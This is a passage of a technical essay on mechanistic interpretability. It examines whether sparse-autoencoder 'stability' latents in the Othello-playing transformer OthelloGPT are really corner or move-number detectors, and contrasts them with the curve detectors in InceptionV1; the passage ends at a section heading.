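# One Feature or Several: Whether Concepts Such as Board Stability in a Neural Network Are Composed of Simpler Detectors

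## What a feature is, and what it means for one to be composed of others

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Much of this work involves matching those numbers to properties that a person can name, such as a curve in an image or the colour of a piece on a game board. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally. When researchers find a unit whose activity follows some high-level concept, they can then ask whether the network has one feature for that concept or several simpler ones that happen to add up to it.

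Whether a feature is composed of simpler ones is hard to settle, because "composed of" has several meanings, and evidence for one can leave the others open. Board games help separate these meanings because their rules fix exactly when a property holds. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) found units in an Othello-playing network that track whether a disc is safe from capture. They acknowledged that these units might be compositions of edge and corner features.

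### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. These numbers are called *activations*. A list of 512 activations is a vector, or a point in a space with 512 dimensions.

The networks behind current language models are *transformers*. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each position in the sequence. This vector is the *residual stream*. A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on a single position: each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and passes it through a non-linear function, which allows the layer to compute things that no weighted sum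 can, such as a number that is 1 when two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Both components add their results to the stream:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_h \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written, a point that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. Because the stream is a sum, any linear measurement of it splits exactly into contributions from individual components, so a researcher can ask which head or which MLP supplied a given signal. The separate coordinates have no special standing, because the network would behave just as before if the whole space were rotated together with the matrices that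 read from it and write to it.

### Features and directions

That is why researchers look for features along *directions*, meaning vectors in a layer's activation space, and seldom along single coordinates of the stream. The assumption behind the search is the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

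Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the value of property $j$ on that input, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. For example, the vector contains one copy of the corner direction if "this corner is occupied" has the value 1, and none if it has the value 0.

A 512-dimensional space can contain at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may benefit from representing more features than that. Some feature directions then overlap, which is called *superposition*, and a measurement along one direction also picks up some activity from overlapping features. This interference is small as long as few features are active at once.

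Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, proposed that more complex directions arise from some "basic set" of meaningful directions, and used the word "feature" only for members of that set. They took no position on whether networks really consist of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead count any subspace of the activations as a feature. Their definition allows for features that need several dimensions, and experiments must determine whether a given feature means anything.

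### Probes and sparse autoencoders

There are two common ways of finding directions. With a *linear probe*, the researcher names a property in advance, labels many inputs with it, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

The probe learns only the matrix $W$, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A probe that beats its baselines shows that a linear classifier can recover the property from that layer, but not that the network has a feature for it. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives the example of a layer with one neuron for each pairing of shape and colour, such as red circle, red square and blue circle. A probe for "red" will succeed because the probe itself adds up the neurons for red things. But the layer represents red circles and red squares as unrelated items, and Olah sees no reason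 to say that it has a "red" feature.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that rebuilds the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$
$$\hat{x} = W_d\, z + b_d$$
$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a weight matrix, with constant offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the columns of $W_d$, weighted by the entries of $z$. The third line is the loss that training minimises. It adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the total size of the entries in $z$, scaled by an adjustable weight $\lambda$. The penalty keeps most of these entries at zero.

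Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is its *decoder direction*, which Bricken and colleagues hold to length one. It is useful to distinguish latents from features because we are trying to find out whether the two coincide. One reason they might not is that the researcher chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons.

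The penalty can also lead an autoencoder to merge two features into one latent. Suppose two perpendicular directions always appear together, each at strength 1. Two separate latents rebuild their sum at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing midway between them rebuilds it with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the merged latent, even if the rest of the network handles the two properties separately. Shi and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which autoencoders split one feature of the network into several latents. They also cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Because training begins from random numbers, fixed by a *seed*, a common check is to train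 again from another seed and see which latents recur.

### Scoring a match and testing a cause

Researchers often measure how well a latent matches a concept by its *AUROC*, the probability that the latent is more active on a random input for which the concept holds than on a random input for which it does not. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A latent that rises and falls with the concept will have a high AUROC even if it has nothing to do with the concept inside the network.

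For that reason researchers also intervene. In an *ablation* they remove a unit or direction from the activations and watch what changes downstream. For a direction $d$ of length one, the simplest version is

$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\, d$$

which leaves everything perpendicular to $d$ alone. Other versions replace a unit's activity with its average, or add a direction instead of taking one away. Joshi and colleagues put probes and autoencoders on the lowest rung of a ladder of causal evidence, where one learns only that two things go together, and put ablations one rung up. An ablation shows that changing the unit changes the output on the inputs tested. It does not show that the unit is the only place where the network does the job.

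### Othello, and why corners are safe

World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello* describes a game for two players, Black and White, on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must *outflank* at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The player then flips every disc outflanked by the new one to their own colour. Players must move if they can and pass otherwise. Once placed, a disc stays on its square for the rest of the game. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

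To flip a disc, the opponent needs discs on both sides of it along some line. A corner disc has neighbours on only one side along every line through it, so it can never be flipped. A disc elsewhere on an edge has neighbours on both sides only along the edge. If one of those neighbours is a corner disc of the same colour, the opponent can never have a disc on that side, so the edge disc can't be flipped either. The same is true of the next disc along the edge if it is also that colour. Rose (2005), in *Othello*, calls discs that can never be flipped *stable discs* and shows a position with 21 of them.

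Whether a disc on an edge is stable depends on which player holds which squares. If White holds the corner a1, Black holds the adjacent square b1, and c1 is empty, White can play c1 and flip b1. A disc inside the board needs protection along four lines at once. A disc in a corner is always stable, so for a corner "occupied" and "stable" are the same property.

### OthelloGPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The main version, now usually called OthelloGPT, was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict a legal next move, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared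 with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded all games starting with one particular move of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which rules out the explanation that the network had memorised games.

Good Othello players value corners because discs there can never be flipped, but OthelloGPT was trained on random games, so its training did not reward winning. If it represents stability at all, it most likely does so to keep track of disc colours, since a disc that cannot flip needs no further updating.

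Li and colleagues then probed for the state of the board. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while non-linear probes brought the error down to 1.7%, so they concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes for these labels reached 99% accuracy halfway through the network and 99.6% at best, which showed that the board was linearly readable after all.

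They also tested whether the network uses these directions. If it does, adding the "mine" direction for a square to the stream should make the network predict moves as if the disc there had been flipped. After the edit, its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. They also compared the "empty" direction for a square with what the first layer's attention heads write to the stream once someone has played there. The cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for identical directions through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite, averaged −0.862. This suggests that "empty" is close to "no one has played on this square so far".

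In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learn the board layout. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report that the model's earlier layers compute the board state, and layers 5 and 6 do much of the computation that turns it into legal moves.

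### Four readings of a "stability" unit

Suppose a latent is active when the disc on b1 is stable. Let $c$ be 1 when I hold the corner a1 and 0 otherwise, and let $e$ be 1 when I hold the edge square b1 and 0 otherwise. Ignoring rarer ways for b1 to become safe, my disc there is stable when $c$ and $e$ are both 1. Four different situations inside the network could explain this latent.

One kind of composition is *vector composition*, in which the feature's direction is a weighted sum of the directions of simpler features. The decoder direction for "b1 is stable" might be roughly the direction for "a1 is mine" plus the direction for "b1 is mine", so adding it to the stream would have about the same effect as adding those two. The claim is informative only if a few simpler features are enough, because a large dictionary usually spans all 512 dimensions, and any vector can then be built from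 enough of its directions. For the same reason, a feature is "atomic", the usual word for one that does not decompose, only relative to the method that was used to try to decompose it.

*Computed composition* concerns how the network computes the feature's value. A neuron in an early MLP might read both signals and output $\text{ReLU}(c + e - 1)$, which is 1 when a1 and b1 are both mine and 0 otherwise. It could then write the result along a direction perpendicular to both original directions. Comparing directions within a single layer would not reveal where such a feature came from. A researcher would have to trace the weights back, or remove the corner signal early on and see whether the stability signal disappears.

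Under *label-only composition*, nothing in the network computes stability. The network has a corner feature and an edge feature, and "stability" is an observer's name for their joint activity. An analyst might notice that the corner and edge latents are both active whenever b1 is stable, and label the pair "stability". A linear probe would not reveal this mistake, because it can learn the rule "$c + e$ is greater than 1.5" and classify every case correctly, even though the threshold is in the probe and not in the network. The probe would fail only on certain other combinations, such as absolute disc colour. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. No threshold on a weighted sum of ownership and turn can reproduce that rule, which fits the poor results of the first Othello probes.

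Finally, the unit might be a *mere correlate*, tracking some other property that tends to occur with the concept. Late boards have more stable discs than early ones, so a latent that only grew with the move number would get a fairly high AUROC for stability. Such a latent is plausible in OthelloGPT. Nanda and colleagues found that from around move 30 the network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board, and they suggested that it uses shortcuts in the endgame. Comparing only boards with the same number of moves would expose such a latent.

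Some of these kinds of composition can occur together. Vector composition describes the geometry of one layer and computed composition describes a calculation across layers, so a network could compute stability from corners and edges and also represent it along a direction that overlaps with theirs. Label-only composition rules out a computed stability feature. Du and colleagues suggest that stability is a composition of corner and edge features, which could mean vector, computed or label-only composition.

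### Having parts and being one feature

Computed and label-only composition differ in what later layers can read, but they are easy to confuse because in both, stability "comes from" corners and edges. Suppose the early neuron above has written its result into the stream, and a later neuron reads that result but not the corner and edge directions. Removing the corner signal before the early neuron computes stability silences the later neuron. Removing it afterwards has no effect, because the stability signal is already in the stream. Removing the stability direction at that point silences the later neuron even though the corner and edge signals are intact. Stability here is composed of simpler features, but it is also one feature in the sense that a later neuron reads it as a single quantity.

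In a label-only network, the last of those experiments comes out differently because there is no separate stability direction to remove. A probe fitted to stability would return some mixture of the corner and edge directions, and removing that mixture would damage both. So an ablation that changes the output is good evidence for a single feature only if the experimenter also checks that the parts survived.

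A real example from OthelloGPT is whether a disc flipped on the last move. This concept has parts because it is defined as a difference between two successive boards. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless found that a linear probe detects it well, with an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, reaching 97 out of 100 in the later layers. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a square also made the network predict moves much as if that flip had not taken place, with 0.49 errors per position compared with 1.69 without the edit. This suggests that the network uses a single "flipped" feature, but the evidence is not quite conclusive, because a disc that has just flipped necessarily has its new owner's colour. The "flipped" direction may therefore contain some of the colour direction, and the error count doesn't show how much of the effect comes from subtracting each.

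"It has parts" is therefore a claim about how the network computes a feature, and "it is not one feature" is a claim about how the rest of the network uses it. The first claim is nearly always true. OthelloGPT receives only a list of moves, so it must compute everything it represents about the board, even the colour of a single disc, from something simpler. Finding corner and edge detectors upstream of a stability latent would be no surprise, and would not count against a stability feature. It would count against one if later layers made no use of stability beyond what they already take directly from the corners and edges.

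## Stability features in an Othello-playing transformer

Du and colleagues provide the evidence that a network might represent stability. They trained their own OthelloGPT, ran sparse autoencoders on every layer and searched for latents that are active when particular discs are safe. Several latents matched well, the best with an AUROC of 0.95. But the square-by-square scores in their appendix suggest simpler explanations. The best-scoring latents look like detectors for an occupied corner, and the latents that match the most squares could reflect how far the game has gone.

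### How the study measured stability

The network has the same eight-layer design as the original OthelloGPT and learned from the same synthetic games. The autoencoders read the residual stream at the end of each layer. Latent numbers in the published tables go up to 1016, so the dictionaries probably have 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions in the residual stream. In a first experiment, on disc colour, Du and colleagues trained autoencoders from ten seeds and found that the most discriminating latents in layer 1 concentrate on corner and edge squares. The network therefore seems to have the parts from which it could build stability as early as layer 1.

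For stability they took 52 board positions from each of 2,000 games, which makes 104,000 boards, and labelled every square of every board as stable or not. They treated a latent as "on" if its activation was above zero and "off" otherwise, and compared this with the label for one square at a time. For a latent that is only ever on or off, the AUROC reduces to an average of two fractions:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FN}} + \frac{\text{TN}}{\text{TN}+\text{FP}}\right)$$

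Among boards with a stable disc on the square, TP is the number where the latent is on and FN is the number where it is off. Among the remaining boards, FP is the number where the latent is on and TN is the number where it is off. The first fraction is thus the share of stable cases where the latent is on, and the second is the share of other boards where it is off.

Du and colleagues looked for pairs of a latent and a square with an AUROC above 0.8. These matches were most common in layers 2 to 4, and they concluded that the other layers do not appear to learn stability. For the twenty latents in their main table, 138 of 192 matches fall in those three layers. They then repeated the analysis with what they call a second seed, which was a second OthelloGPT and not just a second autoencoder for the same network. There the concentration was weaker, with 109 of 199 matches in layers 2 to 4,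 and two latents went on matching six or seven squares each in layer 8. (These sums are approximate, because a few rows in the tables do not add up.)

The differences between the two networks led Du and colleagues to qualify their result. They wrote that the latents they had interpreted as stability might be "a composition of related but more granular features", such as the presence of discs in edge or corner configurations. They left the question to future work and suggested isolating and perturbing the corner detectors.

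### What the labels count as stable

Du and colleagues define a stable disc in the usual way, but their labels only approximate this definition. They label an occupied square as stable if it is a corner, an edge square directly next to a stable square, or an interior square with eight stable neighbours.

Every corner disc is stable, so a latent with an AUROC of 0.95 for stability on a corner square is good at detecting whether the corner is occupied, but the score is not evidence that it detects anything more.

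The edge rule also ignores colour, which is a bigger problem. It counts a disc on b1 as stable even if the opponent holds a1 and can flip the disc by playing c1. Applied repeatedly, the rule counts an edge disc as stable whenever an unbroken run of discs of any colour connects it to a corner. The label therefore depends only on which squares are occupied, so one could compute it from the list of moves without knowing that discs flip.

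Read literally, the interior rule never applies, because every interior square has other interior squares among its neighbours, so none could be the first to qualify. This leaves only the 28 squares on the rim of the board, which include every square in the published AUROC lists. Othello players also care about stable discs inside the board, but the study has no usable labels for those.

So "stability", as labeled in this dataset, is a composition of simpler properties. For an edge square next to a corner, it mostly means that both the corner and the square are occupied. We can't tell from the labels what the network represents.

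### Latents that look like corner detectors

A latent can score well on the stability of an edge square while tracking nothing but the corner next to it. Take 1,000 boards, with invented counts. The corner is occupied on 300 of them. The neighbouring square counts as stable on 240, and on 220 of those the corner is occupied. (On the other 20, a run of discs reaches the square from the far end of the edge.) A latent that is on exactly when the corner is occupied catches 220 of the 240 stable cases and stays off on 680 of the other 760 boards:

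$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{220}{240} + \frac{680}{760}\right) \approx 0.91$$

This score is far above the 0.8 threshold, even though the latent carries no information about the neighbouring square beyond what the corner provides. Suppose the disc one square further along the edge counts as stable on 200 boards, and the corner is occupied on 170 of those. The same latent then scores 0.84. The score falls with distance because the corner is often occupied before the run of discs reaches the more distant square.

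Latents 917 and 850 in layer 2 show the same decline. Du and colleagues number the squares from 0 to 63, apparently row by row, so the corners are 0, 7, 56 and 63. The table below gives the AUROC of three latents on a corner and on successive squares along one edge from that corner. The last column gives the AUROC on the corner's neighbour along the other edge. A dash marks a square missing from the published list of top scores.

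| Latent | Layer | Corner | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away | 4 away | 5 away | Neighbour on other edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 917 | 2 | 0.948 (square 7) | 0.907 | 0.891 | 0.877 | 0.864 | 0.851 | 0.859 |
| 850 | 2 | 0.950 (square 56) | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.856 | – | 0.855 |
| 947 | 4 | 0.900 (square 0) | 0.877 | 0.857 | 0.844 | – | – | 0.868 |

The interpretation of these rows as corner detectors is an inference from the scores, and Du and colleagues do not make it. But the rows are hard to reconcile with a latent for the stability of any particular edge disc. In the invented example, a perfect latent for the neighbouring square would score 1 on that square and 0.85 on the corner, whereas all three latents in the table score highest on the corner.

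The scores also show that latents 917 and 850 respond to an occupied corner whichever player holds it. A latent that was active only for "this corner is mine" would detect roughly half of the occupied corners, so its AUROC would be about 0.75 even with no false positives. To reach 0.95, a latent must detect at least 90% of them. Stability on an edge depends on whether the colours match, and a corner detector that ignores colour does not register this.

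Worse, the labels may give a corner detector a higher score than a real stability feature. Suppose that on 90 of the 240 boards where the neighbouring disc is labelled stable, the opponent could still flip it. A latent that tracked true stability perfectly would be on for only the other 150. Its AUROC would be about 0.81, compared with 0.91 for the corner detector. Ranking latents by AUROC would put the corner detector first. If a slightly higher share of the discs were flippable, the stability feature would fall below the threshold and might be discarded.

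A plain corner detector should score about equally on both neighbours of its corner, and latent 947 nearly does. But in the table, latent 917 scores 0.907 on one neighbour and 0.859 on the other, and latent 850 has a similar gap. The labelling program could have caused these gaps if it went through the board once, row by row from square 0, and marked corners as it reached them. It would reach square 6 before marking the corner at square 7, so square 6 could count as stable only if a run of discs stretched all the way from square 0. It would reach square 15, directly below the corner, after marking the corner, so square 15 would need only a disc of its own and one in the corner. By the same reasoning, the corner at 56 should have a weak neighbour at 48, and the corner at 0 should have none. Both predictions match the tables, so part of the pattern is probably an artefact of the labelling.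 The code that Du and colleagues released would show whether the labelling ran in a single pass and whether it checked colours in a way the paper doesn't describe.

Some latents don't fit the corner explanation. In layer 7, latent 687 matches six squares, five of them in the middle of the bottom edge, with scores between 0.82 and 0.85, but it doesn't match the corner at the end of that edge. Latent 385 appears in the list for layer 2 with a single square, 55, which is next to a corner, though the summary table puts its only match in layer 3. These two latents are better candidates for something specific to edges, although latent 687 could simply track how full the bottom row is.

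### Latents that match squares all round the board

Du and colleagues single out latents 108 and 349 as encoding stability because they match the most squares. Latent 108 matches 24 squares in layer 2 and 23 in layer 3, and latent 349 matches 26 in layer 4. Their squares in the lists of top scores come from all four edges of the board.

This breadth counts against the interpretation. The study treats a latent as either on or off for any one board. If latent 108 is on when square 61 is stable and also when square 5, on the opposite side of the board, is stable, then a later layer cannot use it to distinguish which of the two is stable. At most it could represent something global, such as "there are many stable discs around the edge".

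Another global property, how late it is in the game, would produce similar scores. A small calculation shows how far this alone can go. Let $t$ be the fraction of the game that has passed, and assume that boards are spread evenly over the game and that each rim square is occupied with probability $t$, independently of the others. If a square counts as stable only when $n$ particular squares are all occupied, the probability of this is $t^n$. Now take a latent that switches on at time $s$ and stays on until the end. Its two fractions are

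$$\frac{\text{TP}}{\text{TP}+\text{FN}} = 1 - s^{n+1}, \qquad \frac{\text{TN}}{\text{TN}+\text{FP}} = \frac{(n+1)s - s^{n+1}}{n}$$

The average of the two is highest when $s = (n+1)^{-1/n}$, where the AUROC is $(1+s)/2$. For a corner, where $n = 1$, the best possible AUROC is 0.75, which is below the threshold. It rises to 0.79 for $n = 2$, 0.85 for $n = 5$ and 0.86 for $n = 6$.

A latent that worked purely as a clock would therefore match edge squares and miss corners. Latent 108 matches 24 squares in layer 2, and the board has 24 non-corner edge squares. None of the five squares with published scores is a corner, and if the program did label the board in a single pass, each of them needs a run of five or six discs. The scores range from 0.853 to 0.860. Their close agreement with the calculation is partly luck, because the assumptions are so crude, but it shows that a latent can score this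 high without detecting stability.

Move number alone does not explain every result. In layer 5, latent 349 reaches an AUROC of 0.805 on square 8, next to a corner, where the calculation gives a maximum of 0.79 for a latent that tracks only the move number. Latent 349 may instead track how full the edge of the board is. The published AUROCs cannot distinguish these possibilities, because Du and colleagues pooled boards from all stages of the game.

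Later work on the same kind of network has controlled for move number more carefully. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied how OthelloGPT's activations change when a move breaks the rules. In one analysis, they call the move index "the strongest nuisance variable". They sampled 40 events at each of 25 move numbers so that no stage of the game could dominate. Their detector for illegal moves also compares each activation change with the average for legal games at the same move number. They didn't use these controls to study stability, but the same approach would be easy to apply to latents 108 and 349. If these latents only track the move number, their AUROCs should drop to about 0.5 when the boards being compared have the same number of moves.

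Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* shows that a probe can score highly on a property by using information that is merely correlated with it. Baldwin generated games by four types of player, each of which chose the legal move closest to its favourite corner 80% of the time. A linear probe on a network trained on these games identified the player type with 99% accuracy. A probe on an ordinary OthelloGPT, which had never seen such players in training, still reached 93%. Discs pile up near the favourite corner, so any network that tracks the board carries most of the information about player type. The ordinary network's high score therefore did not mean that it had a feature for player types.

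One remedy is to let simpler descriptions compete with the interesting one. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for a transformer trained on random games on a six-by-six board. Zhang fitted a small decision tree to each latent, using about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the position, among them the phase of the game and the state of the corners. For 35.8% of the autoencoder latents in the first layer, the tree predicted whether the latent was on with an F1 score above 0.99. By the last layer this share had fallen to 6.8%. A latent like 917 would presumably come out of such an analysis as "corner occupied", and a latent like 108 as "late game". Zhang had no description for stability, so a real stability latent would appear as a tree with branches for a corner and an edge square, or would remain unexplained. (In the review of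 earlier work, Zhang cites stability as a discovery of Du and colleagues without mentioning their doubts about it.)

### Comparing latents across layers and networks

The main table in the study follows each latent number from layer 1 to layer 8. Latent 349, for example, has 26 matches in layer 4, 13 in layer 5 and 9 in layer 6. This comparison makes sense only if latent 349 is the same thing in each layer. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) decomposed a smaller Othello network in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They explain that if researchers train a separate dictionary at each layer, every layer gets its own set of directions, and researchers have to work out which concepts correspond before comparing them. Latent 349 in one dictionary may be unrelated to latent 349 in another.

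Du and colleagues do not state whether they trained one dictionary for all layers or one for each, but the tables suggest that the latents' numbering is related across layers. Four latents have matches in layer 2 according to the main table, and three of them (64, 108 and 850) also have matches in layer 3, where only eight latents have any. With about 1,024 latents and unrelated numbering, the chance of this would be less than 1% for each of the three. Perhaps they used a single dictionary for every layer, or each layer's training began from the same random weights and produced similar latents. The switch from latent 108 to latent 349 between layers 3 and 4 would reflect a change in the network's activations if there was a single dictionary, but could be an accident of training if there were several.

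Du and colleagues suggest that matches drop after layer 4 because later layers use their capacity for other aspects of the board. But the drop could also come from how the dictionary divides up the same information. If a later layer has one latent for "this corner is mine" and another for "this corner is yours", each responds to only about half of the occupied corners and scores around 0.75. Both would fall below the threshold, and the corner would disappear from the stability maps even though the network still represented it.

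The second network's list has latents 90, 67 and 403 at the top, but the numbering is arbitrary and can't be compared between networks. The profiles are more alike, since latent 403 matches 24 squares in layer 2, as latent 108 does in the first network, and many latents in both match exactly seven. It is unknown whether the second network's latents also peak on corners, because the published square-by-square scores cover only the first network. Even a perfect replication would show only that a latent recurs. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, latents that reappear in independently trained autoencoders carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction, but a recurring latent can still be a corner detector.

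### Whether the network has any use for stability

Du and colleagues describe stability as a concept that reflects "board control and long-term planning". It does for people and for programs that play to win. Iago, an Othello program that Paul Rosenbloom wrote in the early 1980s, used both edge and internal stability to evaluate positions, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. But OthelloGPT's training involves no long-term strategy, as Du and colleagues note. It teaches the network to spread its predictions evenly over all the legal moves, as Singh and colleagues point out.

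Stability also does not help predict the next move. The legal moves depend only on the colours of the discs on the board and whose turn it is, not on whether a disc could flip later. Stability is therefore what *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls an "NTP-useless" feature, one that a perfect next-token predictor could do without.

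Networks also learn features that don't help predict the next move, and Rofin and colleagues trace this to two indirect routes. In *pre-caching*, attention heads at later positions read from earlier ones, so training can strengthen a feature at move 20 because it improves the prediction at move 30. In *circuit sharing*, the network applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions also appears at others where it isn't. They tested this on an Othello network by comparing squares that affect the next legal moves (useful) with squares that do not (useless). Linear probes recovered the useful squares more accurately, and the gap grew with depth. For the useless squares, the direct effect of next-move prediction on learning was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from −4.69 to 2.74 on their measure of influence. The intervals for pre-caching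 (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) were both above zero.

A stability feature could still arise without an immediate use, but in fewer ways. Circuit sharing would not explain it, because it spreads a feature from positions where the feature helps predict the next move, and stability does not help with that at any position. The remaining explanations are pre-caching and some by-product of other learning. Pre-caching would require stability to make later board tracking easier, for example by letting a later position copy the owner of a stable disc from an earlier one. Nobody has shown that OthelloGPT does this. It is also unclear how much computation this would save, since the network runs the same eight layers at every position whether or not a disc is stable.

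A player can never place a disc on an occupied square, so the network must track which squares, including corners, are occupied to predict the next move. Training therefore directly rewards a detector for occupied corners from the first layer onwards, but rewards a stability feature only indirectly, if at all. This makes the corner explanation of latents 917 and 850 more plausible, even without considering their scores.

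None of this evidence is causal. Du and colleagues did not remove any of the latents or compare their decoder directions, so their results cannot distinguish vector composition from computed composition, or show whether later layers read stability as a single quantity. They propose perturbing the corner detectors, which would be a start, although its effects may be hard to isolate. When Baldwin edited the network's activations to change the colour of the disc on corner a1, the disc on the diagonally adjacent square b2 also changed colour, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlapped. An edit to a corner could therefore disturb the squares around it directly, and an experimenter would have to rule this out before concluding that their stability depends on the corner.

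## Curve detectors built from edge detectors in an image classifier

Scores like those of Du and colleagues can show that a latent correlates with stability, but not how a network would calculate it. The best-documented case of computed composition is in another network, the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1, where some neurons respond to curved lines. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues traced these neurons back to detectors for lines and smaller curves, and the group later rebuilt the whole chain by hand.

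InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each layer applies the same neurons at every position on a grid covering the image. The activation of neuron $k$ at position $p$ is

$$a_k(p) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_j \sum_{\delta} W_{kj}(\delta)\, a_j(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons of the previous layer, $\delta$ runs over a small patch of neighbouring positions, and $b_k$ is a constant offset. For the curve detectors the patch measures five positions by five. The connection from one earlier neuron to one curve detector is therefore a grid of 25 weights, which a researcher can look at as a tiny picture. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons have a special standing here that the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream lack.

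The ten neurons the group studied most closely are in the fifth layer, mixed3b. They respond best to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation.

### Testing what the neurons respond to

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the ten, neuron 379, show clocks. Someone who looked only at those photographs might conclude that the neuron detects clocks rather than curves, so the group tested the neurons in several ways that avoid this problem.

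One researcher first sorted more than 800 photographs from the whole range of activations without seeing how active neuron 379 was for each. He used four categories: a curve in the neuron's preferred orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, and a curve more than 45 degrees off. The neuron's activation separated these categories well. Strong activations nearly always came with good curves, and the most negative values before the ReLU came with curves facing the wrong way.

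The match was much looser at low activations. Neuron 379 is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images that counted as curves seemed to be ones where it was weakly active or inactive. Labelling errors explain part of this, since some curves were too faint for a person to spot reliably. When the group weighted each case by how much it adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. An AUROC that treats every non-zero activation alike, like the one in the stability study, could easily rank neuron 379 below a neuron with a less interesting function.

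For more control, the group drew curves of many orientations and radii and recorded each neuron's response. The best drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs, and changing the colour or fill made little difference. These results rule out the clock explanation because a plain drawn arc contains no clock.

The group also used the drawings to test a closer alternative explanation, that the neurons respond to any shape with an edge at the right angle. It drew sharp corners and rounded them in steps. The neurons responded weakly when one side of a corner lined up with part of their preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. But the neurons do have flaws, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift their activation by several standard deviations.

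To check that the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, the group took photographs that activated one neuron and rotated them. As the photographs turned, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron with the next orientation rose. The resulting *tuning curves*, which plot activation against angle, are bumps that together cover the circle except for a few gaps.

Finally, the group used *feature visualisation*, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron as active as possible. This produced curves every time. The method gives causal evidence about the input, since each change to the image is there only because it raised the activation. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah applies it to a neuron that is active on photographs of dogs' heads. The visualisation contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement,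 which suggests that the neuron detects the whole head rather than only snouts or a kind of fur found on heads.

The stability latents raise the same problem as the snout example, since they may be responding to an occupied corner rather than to stability. An experimenter can't adjust a list of Othello moves in tiny steps, as one can with pixels, but can construct games in which the corner is occupied and the disc beside it is not stable. This is similar to how the group drew sharp corners to compare with curves.

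### Reading the circuit from the weights

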